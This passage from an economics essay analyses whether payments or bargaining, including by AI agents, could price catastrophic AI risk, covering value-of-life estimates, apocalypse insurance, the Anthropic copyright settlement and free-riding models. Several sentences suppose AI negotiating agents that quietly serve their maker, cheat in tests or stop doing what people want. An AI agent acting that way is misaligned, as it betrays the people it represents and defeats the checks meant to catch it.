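Jones's assumptions show where the approximation fails. If an American consumes $56,000 a year, expects to live another 40 years, and her life is worth 180 years of consumption, then each remaining year is worth 4.5 years of consumption. Jones's formula for satisfaction is, in its simplest form, u = *ū* − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's level and *ū* is the upper limit on satisfaction. At today's consumption, *c* = 1 and satisfaction is 4.5, so the limit is 5.5. Unlimited wealth would raise her satisfaction by only 22%. She would therefore refuse any sum to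 accept a risk of death above 1 ÷ 5.5, or about 18%.

The table gives yearly sums for the rest of her life. It leaves out discounting, and it applies Jones's formula to a question he does not ask in that paper.

| Risk of death | Simple multiplication | Most she would pay to avoid it | Least she would take to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,500 | $2,400 | $2,700 |
| 10% | $25,000 | $17,000 | $56,000 |
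| 15% | $38,000 | $23,000 | $216,000 |
| 20% | $50,000 | $27,000 | No sum is enough |

At a 1% risk the three figures are nearly the same, which is why the standard method works for faulty cars. At a 10% risk a developer would have to double her consumption for life to compensate her. The highest risk that people would accept for money is lower for richer people, because they are already closer to the ceiling. Someone who consumes twice as much as she does would refuse any sum for a risk above 9%.

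The limits depend on how quickly the formula assumes extra money becomes worth less to people as they get richer. In slides from August 2025, Jones recalls an earlier thought experiment in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. People accept a 33% chance of extinction if the value of extra money falls fairly slowly, but 2% or less if it falls faster, as in the table's formulas.

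The best reply to the table is that a developer might offer something other than money. Jones finds that if AI also halves death rates, for example by curing cancer and heart disease, even people who put little value on extra consumption accept a risk of about 25%, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. For someone who believes in that benefit, the price of a smaller risk could be negative, since she would pay to have the technology sooner. The developer would still have to persuade her that the cures will come and that she could not get them a little later from a safer company. It would also have nothing similar to offer a healthy person who doubts the cures.

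### Paying to avoid a risk and accepting payment to bear it

Limited income helps explain the gap in the table between what people would pay and what they would accept, but experiments find a gap even when the sums are small. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave coffee mugs to half of a group of students and let them trade with the rest. The mugs were assigned at random, so about half should have been traded. Far fewer were, because the typical owner wanted about twice what the typical buyer offered.

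Risks of death can produce much larger gaps. *Toward a Positive Theory of Consumer Choice* (Thaler, 1980) describes asking people what they would pay for a cure if they had a 1 in 1,000 chance of having caught a fatal disease, and what they would want to be paid to run the same risk in a medical study. Typical answers were $200 for the cure and $10,000 for the study. No money changed hands, so the answers may overstate what people would actually pay or accept.

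Practice can shrink the gap for ordinary goods. Shogren, Shin, Hayes and colleagues (1994), in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, had people bid in repeated auctions with real money. The gap closed for candy bars and mugs but persisted for food that carried a lower risk of illness. They attributed the difference to the availability of substitutes. A person who sells a mug can buy another one like it, but her health has no close substitute.

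Nothing can substitute for a surviving human population. The value of a statistical life, as used here, comes from what people pay to reduce a risk, so it applies when developers have the right to impose the risk and the public pays them for safety. If people instead have the right to be free of the risk, developers must pay them what they would accept to bear it, and $80 trillion is probably too low.

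### Starrett's market without a price

Even when every victim can name a sum, a market in permissions to cause harm may have no price at which supply equals demand. The economist David Starrett published this result in 1972, and Murty (2006), in *Externalities and Fundamental Nonconvexities*, explains it with a firm that can always shut down. Suppose a laundry earns $100 a day in clean air and loses $10 for each unit of smoke from nearby factories. After ten units it closes, and further smoke costs it nothing. If factories pay $1 a unit for permission to smoke, the laundry loses money by selling ten permissions, but it comes out $900 ahead by closing and selling 1,000, and its gain keeps growing with each additional permission it sells.

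The laundry therefore wants to sell unlimited permissions at any price above zero. At a price of zero it has no reason to sell, while the factories want as many permissions as they can use. Once smoke has ruined the laundry, more smoke does it no further harm, but each additional permission still brings in the same payment.

Unlike the laundry's owner, who can collect money after the laundry closes, a person who sells permission to endanger her life cannot collect anything after she dies. Each further permission makes her less likely to live to enjoy the payments for earlier ones, so at some point she stops selling. Starrett's argument is therefore weaker for extinction than for smoke. It applies better to losses that people survive, such as an AI disaster that bankrupts a firm whose owners can go on collecting payments.

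Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in Arrovian markets and a Coasian solution*, trace the problem to the way Starrett set up his market, not to externalities as such. In Murty's summary, their remedy is to treat the capacity of air, land and water to absorb waste as a limited resource, divide it among the people affected and let them trade. The laundry cannot sell a million permissions, because the air cannot hold that much smoke. In this model, trade leads to an efficient outcome. Conley and Smith, in *Existence and Efficiency of a Price-Taking Equilibrium*, later proved that a broader version has a set of prices at which the market settles.

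Murty accepts the reply for harms that use up a fixed resource, but finds that Starrett's problem remains for harms that firms produce and add to an existing stock, such as greenhouse gases. AI risk belongs to the second group because developers produce it, although it has a natural limit because no probability can exceed 100%. Even with that limit, a market would need people to accept the going price without bargaining over it. *A Reconsideration of the Problem of Social Cost* presents a model in which that assumption is doubtful for global harms, because each owner can act as a monopolist once everyone holds a full set of rights.

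### When payment comes too late

The threat of damages makes a company careful in advance only if it could pay them. In the earlier example, a developer's release carries a 1% chance of destroying 6,000, an expected harm of 60, which a safeguard costing 40 would prevent. If the company is worth only 500, it cannot lose more than that in court, so its expected payment is 1% × 500 = 5, and it has no financial reason to spend 40 on the safeguard. Such a company is judgment-proof. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that judgment-proof companies take too little care and do too much of the risky activity, because they keep all of the gain and bear only part of the loss.

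Insurance can solve the problem for accidents that most people survive. Suppose a hundred people each have a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times their wealth. On average, one will cause it, and the group can cover the bill if each person contributes a tenth of their wealth. A law requiring such insurance makes all members pay for the risk they create, provided that the insurer charges careless members more.

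This arrangement doesn't work for extinction, however rich the company is, because no claimants would be left. An insurer would sell extinction cover for almost nothing because it would never have to pay out, and such a low premium would give the developer no reason to be careful.

### Soares's apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, offers a way around this. Writing as So8res (2023), in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk*, he proposes that developers pay for the risk of extinction in advance, directly to every person whose life they endanger. The premium would rise with the danger, so that reckless development would cost more than a company could afford. He compares it to a charge for flying aircraft over people's houses. Each flight has a tiny chance of crashing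 onto a house, and a small payment to the people below would compensate them and give builders a reason to make safer aircraft.

Soares bases the proposal on property rights. He regards it as a form of theft when a developer keeps the gains from a gamble and leaves other people with the losses, and he thinks believers in free markets should object to it on those grounds. A strict libertarian could therefore support charging AI companies without wanting a regulator.

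Payment in advance solves the problem that the dead cannot collect compensation, but it requires a price that someone can calculate and afford. A commenter on *Apocalypse insurance* estimates one by taking the 0.38% chance that superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) gave to an AI apocalypse before 2100, and valuing the world at 20 years of its output. Spread over 77 yearly payments, the bill is about $100 billion a year, roughly three-quarters of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter calls this a vast underestimate because it ignores the value of human life. At $1 million a life, the same probability gives about $30 trillion, or nearly $400 billion a year.

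Soares would let companies pay partly with a share of their technology's future earnings, but the same commenter sees a loophole. A developer could announce that it will keep 10% of vast future earnings and give humanity 90%, then pay its premium by changing the split to 9% and 91%. On paper everyone would have received an enormous sum, but the developer would carry on as before. But forbidding such payments could stop a project with a 0.38% chance of catastrophe and a 99% chance of making everyone's life far better, just because the developer has no cash yet.

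Soares sees a further difficulty with paying out of future profits. If a safer group would have built the same technology a few years later, the reckless company should be able to borrow only against the extra value it creates by building the technology sooner, which may be small.

Another commenter says he would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million today, but would refuse any sum if he already had $50 million. That fits the earlier calculation, in which the maximum risk people will sell falls as they get richer. Paying everyone at once makes people better off only if there are more goods to buy or the developers' owners consume less. Most of the compensation would therefore have to come from what AI produces, and much of that would arrive after the risk had passed.

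Some libertarians dislike the scheme because it charges people for harm they have not yet done, based on a probability that an official has to choose. One commenter warns that officials could use the same power against activities that a free society should allow. That worry has some basis, since the table of estimates shows that an official could choose almost any premium and find an expert to support it.

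Soares agreed in the discussion that the plan is underspecified and said he had not meant it as a workable policy. He was arguing that it is wrong to gamble with other people's lives without being able to pay, and that the payment has to come first when losing would kill everyone. He doubts that the world has the logistical capacity to run such a scheme, and the unsolved problems he lists include how to assess the risk and how to treat future people. He would prefer a world in which developers had to pay for apocalypse insurance or shut down. Because he does not expect that to happen, he advocates a worldwide, government-enforced halt to AI development, though he is not confident that this would work either.

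## Reaching billions of people, with or without AI agents

Once the two sides have a price in mind, someone has to find the people at risk, explain the offer, agree on terms, transfer the money and check that the developer keeps its promises. Contacting everyone would cost little compared with the harm if the larger estimates of AI risk are right, but it might cost more than the deal is worth if the risk is small. Some people cannot consent at all.

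### What it would cost to contact everyone

Suppose a deal takes ten minutes of each person's time. For 8 billion people, that is about 1.3 billion hours, or $13 billion at $10 an hour, a wage higher than most people earn. If handling each reply and payment costs a dollar, the total is $21 billion. At the earlier value of $1 million a life, a 0.01% chance of killing everyone is an expected harm of $800 billion, so these costs are less than 3% of the harm.

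After paying for the precautions, the deal also has to leave enough gain to cover the cost of bargaining. If removing that risk costs $790 billion, only $10 billion is left to share, which is less than the $21 billion the process would cost. If every major new model needed its own deal, ten deals a year would cost $210 billion, well above the roughly $135 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic together take in.

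Ten minutes is enough to read an offer but hardly enough to judge one, since even AI researchers disagree widely about the risk. Giving each person a working day would cost $640 billion in time alone, which equals most of the expected harm from the 0.01% risk. Negotiation adds little to the cost if the developer makes one public offer that people accept or refuse, but a great deal if each person haggles. The cost of enforcement depends much less on the number of people, because an inspector who checks a developer's safeguards does the same work whether a thousand people rely on the result or eight billion.

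Some people are hard to include. A little over 2 billion people of all ages do not use the internet. Census takers and vaccination teams already visit many of them, and visiting each one at $20 a visit would add about $40 billion. Roughly 2.4 billion people are under 18. Children cannot make a binding contract of this kind, and a parent who agreed for them would be accepting money for a risk to someone else's life. Adults with advanced dementia are in much the same position. These gaps could block the deal if the developer needs everyone's consent, but they would only reduce the number of contributors if the public is paying for restraint.

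### What Anthropic's settlement with authors cost

A recent deal shows what it costs to reach a large group. In August 2024 three authors sued Anthropic for copying books, and a court later let them sue on behalf of other copyright owners in a class action. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* reports that Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training the chatbot Claude on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by saving more than seven million pirated books. Facing a trial that December and possible damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, the company settled for $1.5 billion.

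Most of these figures come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026):

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Works covered | 482,460 |
| Payment per work, before costs | About $3,000 |
| Works claimed by April 2026 | 440,490 (91.3%) |
| People sent a notice | 594,945 |
| Valid requests to opt out, made on time | 350, covering 1,802 works |
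| Lawyers' fees | $101.6 million |
| Other expenses, including about $15 million for administration | $20.9 million |
| Time from lawsuit to first payments | 27 months |

The costs total about $122 million, or 8% of the fund. That is $206 for each person notified, including about $25 for administration. The next table applies these per-person costs to the whole world. Its last column gives the risk of death at which the contact costs equal the harm, again valuing a life at $1 million.

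| Basis for the cost | Per person | World total | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes and a dollar | $2.70 | $21 billion | 1 in 375,000 |
| The settlement's administration | $25 | $200 billion | 1 in 40,000 |
| A working day and a dollar | $81 | $650 billion | 1 in 12,000 |
| All the settlement's costs | $206 | $1.6 trillion | 1 in 4,900 |

Lawyers' fees would not grow in proportion to the number of people, so the figure in the last row is probably too high. Even so, a 1% risk is well above the threshold in every row. A risk of 1 in 10,000 is below the threshold in the last row, and a developer would probably claim that the risk from any single model is lower than that.

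The administrator had unusually good contact information. It collected addresses from more than 170 publishers, the Authors Guild, the Copyright Office and Amazon, and its notices reached people connected with 99.5% of the works. Participation in class actions averages below 10% by some estimates, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The prospect of $3,000 a book probably also encouraged people to file claims.

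Some people still missed the notice or misunderstood it. A Spanish-speaking author in Mexico told the court that she could not understand the notice and had learned of the settlement from a friend the day after the opt-out deadline. The judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, let her opt out late but refused the same request from an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills, to whom the administrator had sent three notices.

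Paying people also took longer than finding them. Authors and publishers have argued over who owns the rights to particular books, and Vigdor's *Authors wrangle with publishers over $1.9 billion Anthropic AI settlement* reports that unclear records complicated the payments. (The $1.9 billion is in Singapore dollars.) Claimants had a week in November 2026 to dispute their shares, according to the administrator's website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. The novelist Courtney Milan, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026), said the first payments arrived later that month and were roughly $2,200 a work. Anthropic still had to pay the rest of the settlement into the fund. Berg's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* (2026) reports that two law firms left out of the fee award have appealed.

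Two law firms and three lead plaintiffs negotiated the settlement for all the authors, and the court treated silence as agreement. By April, the owners of about 40,000 works had neither filed a claim nor opted out, and the settlement ended their legal claims too. That is a tolerable way to settle a dispute over $3,000, but few people would accept it for a risk to their lives.

A deal over AI risk would also lack most of what made this one possible. Copyright law already gave the authors a right, with damages of $200 to $150,000 a work, and the approaching trial gave Anthropic a reason to pay. The parties could list every work the deal covered by its registration number, but no register lists everyone alive. The harm had already happened, so nobody had to estimate its probability. Authors gave up claims about Anthropic's past copying and kept any claims about its future conduct, whereas permission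 to impose a risk would release future claims. Martínez-Olguín's order mentions an earlier proposed settlement over Google Books, which a court rejected because it would have released such claims.

### The case for AI agents

Krier thinks AI agents could do nearly all of this work. Each person would have an agent that learns her preferences over many conversations and negotiates with other people's agents for her. In one of his examples, the agent for a family whose child has asthma asks a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street, and the delivery company's agent works out whether paying is cheaper than a detour. If a neighbour in labour needs the quickest way to hospital, the agents drop the price to zero. Automated escrow accounts and reputation systems would deal with people who don't pay, so nobody would need to sue over a few cents.

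The agents of 10,000 residents could also form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for a factory's extra emissions. Krier concedes that agents bring costs, such as computing and privacy protection, but he suggests that work costing $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies. At one cent a person, bargaining with everyone in the world would cost $80 million. He proposes that governments or charities provide agents for people who cannot afford them, much as courts provide public defenders.

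Others share this expectation. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, writes that AI is "collapsing" Coasean transaction costs and describes a future where agents faithfully represent people. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) gives economic reasons to take the idea seriously. Standard bargaining theories assume both sides are impatient, because human time is scarce. An agent is limited by computing power instead, so it could start negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027 and talk to many owners at once.

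The experiments that Shahidi and colleagues cite mostly concern simpler tasks. In a 2025 field experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, job applicants interviewed by an AI system had better outcomes than those interviewed by people. Another study found that algorithmic help with writing applications raised hiring. On negotiation itself, the chapter cites *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), by Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, which concerns buyers' and sellers' agents dealing directly with each other. Shahidi and colleagues describe agents as already able to negotiate, though imperfectly, and conclude that the net effect of agents on welfare is still an empirical question.

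People disagree about how strict the test should be. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a discussion of the chapter, Rothschild objects that researchers often compare agents with an all-knowing ideal rather than with the people they would replace. He also separates an agent that researches a purchase from one that completes it, because mistakes cost much more in the second case. Accepting a risk of death on someone's behalf requires far more authority than completing a purchase, and no applicant in a hiring experiment gave an agent authority to accept such a risk.

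### What an agent would have to know

An agent saves a person time only when it can decide without asking her. Shahidi and colleagues point out that selling a house is easier to delegate than buying one, because the seller cares mainly about price and speed while the buyer may care about dozens of things. Selling consent to a risk also seems easy to delegate, since the agent needs to know only the lowest price its owner would accept.

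Very few people have worked out what price they would put on a 0.1% chance that everyone dies. An AI agent would have to infer its user's price from smaller choices, such as what she paid for a safer car, and that method fails for large risks.

The agent's designers would also have to decide whether it should correct the gap between what people pay to avoid a risk and what they demand to accept it, or represent that gap faithfully. Krier raises this question and leaves it open. The gap was fiftyfold in Thaler's survey, so this choice could greatly change the price.

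Shahidi and colleagues say that agents must learn when to act alone and when to consult their owners. Most people would surely want their agent to ask before selling permission to endanger their lives. Each owner would then still have to spend the ten minutes, or a working day if she wanted to understand the question, so agents would do least to reduce the largest cost in the first calculation. They could still help by explaining the evidence in her own language and answering her questions, which a printed notice can't do.

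### When making a demand costs nothing

Some transaction costs carry useful information. A commenter on Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute gives the example of job applications. When each one took an evening to write, employers could infer that an applicant wanted the job. Now that AI can write hundreds, employers have more to read and learn less from it. Shahidi and colleagues expect websites to respond by making some actions costly again, for example by charging people to post.

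The same thing could happen with complaints about risk. Someone who spends a day travelling to a public hearing shows that she cares about the outcome. An agent can say its owner is terrified without any effort from either of them, and if the developer pays more to people who are more afraid, every agent has a reason to say so. The developer could remove that incentive by offering everyone the same sum, but it would then lose the detailed knowledge of individual preferences that made agents attractive.

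Payments also invite fraud. At $100 a person, someone who registers a thousand invented people collects $100,000. Shahidi and colleagues discuss systems that would prove each account belongs to a different person, including one that scans irises, but note that these systems need mass adoption to be effective. A worldwide deal would require enrolling billions of people in person, including the 2 billion or so who are offline, which would bring back much of the identification cost.

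### Agents made by the other side

Shahidi and colleagues compare an agent that a platform supplies to the shoes a bowling alley rents out. Such an agent is convenient and works well on that platform, but it may steer customers towards what suits the platform. The alternative is an agent that customers bring with them and control. Rothschild says the agents that businesses now put on their websites serve the business, not the customer they appear to represent. He expects people to move to their own agents, but warns that large platforms could protect themselves by restricting which agents may communicate with theirs.

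Bringing one's own agent to a deal over AI risk might not be enough. Shahidi and colleagues name Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that build agents on their own models, and describe other suppliers as customising models that someone else has trained. A person who wanted a capable negotiator could therefore end up using a model made by the developer she was negotiating with, or by a rival that wanted the same permission. And if she fears that AI systems will stop doing what people want, she has reason to doubt any agent, whoever supplies it.

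Krier's answer is competition, since people will abandon agents that serve them badly if switching is nearly free. That should work for groceries, where a customer can see that she paid too much. But if her agent accepts $50 for a risk that should have cost $500, she won't notice the mistake, because the catastrophe probably won't happen and she will be $50 richer. If it does happen, nobody will be left to switch agents. Customers can still leave an agent that someone catches cheating in a test, so independent testers would have to do most of the checking that customers do in other markets. Models that anyone can download and inspect would make such tests easier.

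Richer parties could have an advantage in the negotiation even if every agent were loyal. Shahidi and colleagues note that if an agent performs better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes. AI developers own or rent more computing power than almost anyone, and the government voucher in Krier's scheme would have to match what they could spend on a negotiation worth billions. Another of Krier's readers worries that people with stronger agents could also cheat the payment system. Researchers argue in Forethought's newsletter that AI could help groups cooperate, and a commenter there asks who controls the system that handles all these deals, since that party would shape every agreement.

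### Does Krier's exception cover a company's accident?

Krier has two reasons for leaving catastrophic risk to the state, and they lead to different answers for an AI developer.

A person who intends to release a deadly virus "is not a market participant to be bargained with". No payment would reliably stop him, and he won't keep a contract. A company that wants to sell a product and might cause a disaster by accident is different. It has a known address, assets and a reputation, and it already signs contracts with suppliers and customers. It is the kind of party Coase had in mind, much like the cattle-raiser in his example.

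The two cases can also overlap. Suppose a company's model could help a terrorist design the virus. Nobody can bargain with the terrorist, but the public could in principle pay the company to add safeguards, or charge it for releasing the model without them. An exception for malice would therefore leave most of what AI developers do open to bargaining.

Krier's other reason is that some risks are "un-priceable". This reason doesn't depend on anyone's motives, since an accident that kills everyone is as final as an attack. But if a company's model added a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the standard method would value that risk at about $1 per person, and it might be odd to call it un-priceable. If the chance were 20%, no sum would persuade the American in the earlier calculation to accept it. On this reading, the exception should depend on the size of the risk.

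If the threshold were low, say one chance in 100,000, the state would have to approve or reject most frontier models, and agents would bargain only over lesser harms. If it were 1%, bargaining would cover risks priced at around $80 trillion worldwide, which no developer could pay. Whatever the threshold, officials would have to estimate a model's risk to know whether it exceeds it, so agents would not spare them the hardest part of regulating.

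Agents could still help the state set a limit. Besides bargaining, Krier proposes using them to give each person an equal say regardless of wealth, and he thinks they could tell governments quickly and in detail what citizens want. Such a system would need no payments, but it would be a form of voting, so people on the losing side would have to accept the risk without having agreed to it.

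## Free riding when the public pays

Suppose developers have the right to impose the risk, as existing law mostly allows, so the public has to pay them to be safer. Suppose also that AI agents make it free to contact people, negotiate and draw up contracts. The deal can still fail, because people who pay nothing get the same protection as those who pay.

Economists call a lower risk of extinction a public good because developers cannot make a model safe only for the people who paid. Eight billion people would pay an average of $100 each to avoid the 0.01% risk discussed earlier. Suppose developers would remove it for $135 billion, about a year's revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic together. That is $17 a person. But if every dollar buys the same amount of safety, one person's $17 removes an eight-billionth of the risk, which is worth about a millionth of a cent to her. She is better off keeping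 the money whatever other people do.

People could escape this trap with a contract under which each pays only if the others do. Bargaining ought to produce such a contract if everyone takes part, but nobody has to take part in a voluntary deal.

### Dixit and Olson's two stages

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argued that earlier accounts of the theorem had overlooked people's freedom to stay out of the bargaining. In their model, each person first decides independently whether to take part. Those who do then bargain without friction and reach the best deal for their own group.

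People can fail to buy a safeguard that is worth more to them than it costs. In a small example, ten people each value a safeguard at 1, and it costs 5.5. It is worth 10 in total, nearly twice its cost. Six or more participants would buy it and split the bill, but if only five take part, they would not buy it, because it is worth only 5 to them.

| People who take part | Safeguard bought? | Each participant ends with | Each absentee ends with |
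|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | No | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.08 | 1 |
| 7 | Yes | 0.21 | 1 |
| 8 | Yes | 0.31 | 1 |
| 10 | Yes | 0.45 | (nobody is absent) |

If exactly six of the ten people take part, nobody gains by switching. A participant who left would lose her 0.08, and a non-participant who joined would drop from 1 to 0.21. But there are 210 ways to choose the six, and everyone would rather be one of the four who stay out. It is also stable for nobody to take part, since one person alone cannot buy anything.

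With nothing to decide who should join, suppose all ten choose in the same way, each joining with probability *p*. This is an equilibrium if joining and staying away are equally good for each person when the others behave like this. Joining helps her only if exactly five of the other nine join, because she is then the sixth and gains 1 − 5.5/6, or about 0.08. If six or more of the others join, they will buy the safeguard without her, and joining costs her a share of the bill. Writing P(*k*) for the chance that exactly *k* of the other nine join, the two choices are equally good when

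P(5) × 0.5/6 = P(6) × 5.5/7 + P(7) × 5.5/8 + P(8) × 5.5/9 + P(9) × 5.5/10.

Each P(*k*) is the usual binomial probability. Putting those in and writing *r* for *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) turns the condition into

10.5 = 66*r* + 24.75*r*² + 5.5*r*³ + 0.55*r*⁴.

The solution is *r* ≈ 0.150, so *p* ≈ 0.13. The chance that at least six of the ten join is then about 0.00065, or 1 in 1,500. Each person's expected gain is 0.0003, compared with 0.45 if all ten joined.

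The probability is so low because a person gains only 0.08 by joining as the sixth member but loses 0.79 by joining as an unneeded seventh. She will join only if she thinks she is much less likely to be the seventh than the sixth, which is true only when few people join.

Larger groups do worse. With a hundred people and a cost of 55.5, 56 of them must join, but each joins with a probability of about 1%, so the group in practice never buys the safeguard. *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation* gives a more general result for a public good that people can buy in any amount. When people choose at random whether to join a procedure that would be efficient if everyone joined, each person becomes less likely to join as the group grows. Letting people give what they like can then do better, because more of them take part.

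### Small costs and the case for compulsion

Dixit and Olson found that outcomes ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but that even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. In the ten-person example, a member of the group of six gains 0.08 by attending, so she leaves if attending costs her more than that, and the group collapses. When everyone chooses at random, joining is better than staying away by at most about 0.00002. If the safeguard is worth $100 to each person, a cost of a fifth of a cent is enough to keep all ten from joining.

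Even if AI agents could bargain at a cost of pennies, as Krier hopes, they would still be too expensive here. They might also make free riding worse. A person who has never thought about free riding may join out of habit or decency, but a loyal agent designed only to maximize her payoff would advise her not to.

Dixit and Olson say a kind of coercion restores efficiency. In the example, a rule that all ten must attend and share the bill leaves each of them 0.45 better off. A tax does the same for a whole country.

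In theory, it might be enough to make people attend the talks, without making them pay. *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (Okada, 2018) models talks in which everyone must be present but anyone can reject a proposal, and each rejection carries a small risk that the talks end for good. The participants reach an efficient deal and share the gains, but they all know how much the deal is worth to everyone else. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved that when people can hide what they would pay, a large group in which everyone has a veto will almost never reach a deal. A government that wanted millions of people to fund a safeguard would therefore have to compel them to pay as well as to attend. It could still bargain with the developer over the price, but members of the public would vote instead of bargaining with each other.

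### Is staying away a fair assumption?

*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) describes two replies from defenders of the theorem before offering a new example. The first is that the theorem assumes clear property rights, and nobody clearly owns a good that they cannot keep others from using. The second is that Dixit and Olson's game has efficient equilibria, so Dixit and Olson need to explain why people would fail to find one.

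Ellingsen and Paltseva's example has neither feature. Two families share an island with no electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. The best plan is to buy the good cable together, which leaves each family with a gain of 8. But if one family refuses to contribute and plans to buy access later at a price that splits the benefit equally, the other family, buying alone, ends with 5 from the poor cable and only 4 from the good one, so it buys the poor one. The family that refused ends with 10, more than it would have gained by cooperating, even though the owner could cut it off. Nobody can be cut off from the benefit of a lower risk of extinction.

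The example depends on how one models the talks. In the 2016 proof from Ellingsen and Paltseva's *Confining the Coase Theorem*, two parties reach an efficient outcome even when taking part is voluntary. Ellingsen and Paltseva also question part of Dixit and Olson's definition of a voluntary deal. They think it should be uncontroversial that a person can refuse to listen to offers for as long as she likes, but more debatable that by refusing she also gives up the chance to make an offer of her own first.

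Okada replies that the talks need not end when some people stay away. In an example he takes from Ellingsen and Paltseva, four people have, say, $100 each, and every dollar put into a common project returns 40 cents to each of the four. If all of them contribute everything, each ends with $160. If one stays out and the other three contribute everything, the three end with $120 each and the absentee with $220. The total is then $580 instead of $640, so all four can gain by reopening the talks and splitting the missing $60 equally, which leaves the absentee with $235 and the others with $135 each. Okada proves that if the talks are unlikely to break down, they have an equilibrium in which everyone joins at once. Under a further condition, repeated renegotiation eventually brings everyone in.

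The absentee does best in this example, so people still have a reason to hold back at first. The reply also needs time, full information and contracts that cost nothing to write. If the developer releases the model during the talks, there is nothing left to negotiate about that release. Okada himself describes an older form of the problem, which he traces to Pamela Oliver and Elinor Ostrom: any arrangement that gets people to fund a public good is itself a public good, so people can free ride on setting it up.

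### What people do in the laboratory

Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, had people play Dixit and Olson's game, in which players first choose whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain over the public good. The outcomes fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson had predicted, particularly with more players. Letting people talk before they chose did little to help them coordinate.

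In other experiments too, people were readier to join than the calculation suggests, provided that others joined. Okada describes a four-person experiment by Michael Kosfeld and colleagues (2009) in which people were reluctant to go ahead with an agreement if anyone stayed out. On average, about 75% of the groups that formed an agreement included all four players. Results were worse in Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, where the agreement demanded more. Few players joined a coalition whose rules required members to take full account of each other's benefits, and asking less of members did not attract more of them. Letting each member propose a minimum contribution and binding everyone to the lowest proposal did help.

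A modest amount of goodwill could make a large difference in a small group. If each of the ten people in the earlier example joined with probability 0.5 instead of 0.13, they would buy the safeguard 38% of the time. In a group of millions, chance variation averages out, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the share of people willing to pay exceeds the share needed. Nobody has run such an experiment with millions of people, or with a good whose benefit most of them doubt.

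### Pledges that bind only if enough people pledge

People are reluctant to pay for a public good partly because they fear wasting their money. An assurance contract removes that fear, because each pledge becomes binding only if the total reaches a target. The crowdfunding website Kickstarter works this way.

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains the idea with a town that must build a six-foot dike to stop a flood. A person who helps when too few others do wastes her effort, so the mayor promises that work will start only if enough people turn up. She may still hope that the others will do the work without her. The mayor can prevent this free riding by saying that the town will build the dike only if everyone agrees to help. But if she expects one other person to refuse, she has no reason to walk to the town hall to agree, so she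 will stay at home. Her neighbours, expecting this, will do the same.

Tabarrok's solution is to pay people who pledged when the project fails. In his dominant assurance contract, an organiser asks everyone to pledge a price, and promises a bonus to everyone who pledged if the contract falls short of its target. Suppose the ten people in the safeguard example face a price of 0.6, a bonus of 0.05 and a rule that all ten must pledge. If the other nine pledge, a person gains 0.4 by pledging and nothing by refusing. If any of the others refuses, she gains the 0.05 bonus by pledging and still nothing by refusing. Each person therefore does better by pledging, whatever she expects the others to do. When all ten pledge, the organiser collects 6, spends 5.5 on the safeguard and pays no bonus.

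The contract works this well because every pledge is necessary, but that requirement is unworkable with eight billion people. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing or failing to reply, everyone would pledge only about three times in 10,000, and after each failure the organiser would owe bonuses to almost everyone on Earth. If the target is lower, some people can stay out, and the contract no longer determines which ones.

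Tabarrok also considered an organiser who does not know how much each person values the project. His example spreads valuations evenly between zero and a maximum, and leaves out the project's cost. In a large group, the organiser does best by requiring about half the people to pledge. The contract then succeeds about half the time, and the bonus has to be about as large as the price. To raise $135 billion from half the world, the organiser would ask each person for about $34, and would owe about $135 billion in bonuses if the contract failed. Since success and failure are about equally likely, the organiser would collect almost nothing on average.

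Under his formula, the organiser's expected profit is small. All of it comes from cases where exactly the required number of people pledge, because only then is every pledge decisive. The chance of this is about 8% in a group of 100 and 0.8% in a group of 10,000. The table assumes valuations run from zero to $200, so the average is $100.

| Group | Value of the project to the whole group | Most the organiser can expect to collect after bonuses |
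|---|---|---|
| 100 people | $10,000 | $400 |
| 10,000 people | $1 million | $4,000 |
| 1 million people | $100 million | $40,000 |
| 8 billion people | $800 billion | $3.6 million |

An organiser who had to pay developers $135 billion could break even only if the contract succeeded at most once in about 38,000 attempts. Under these assumptions, dominant assurance contracts fail in a group so large that no single pledge is likely to matter.

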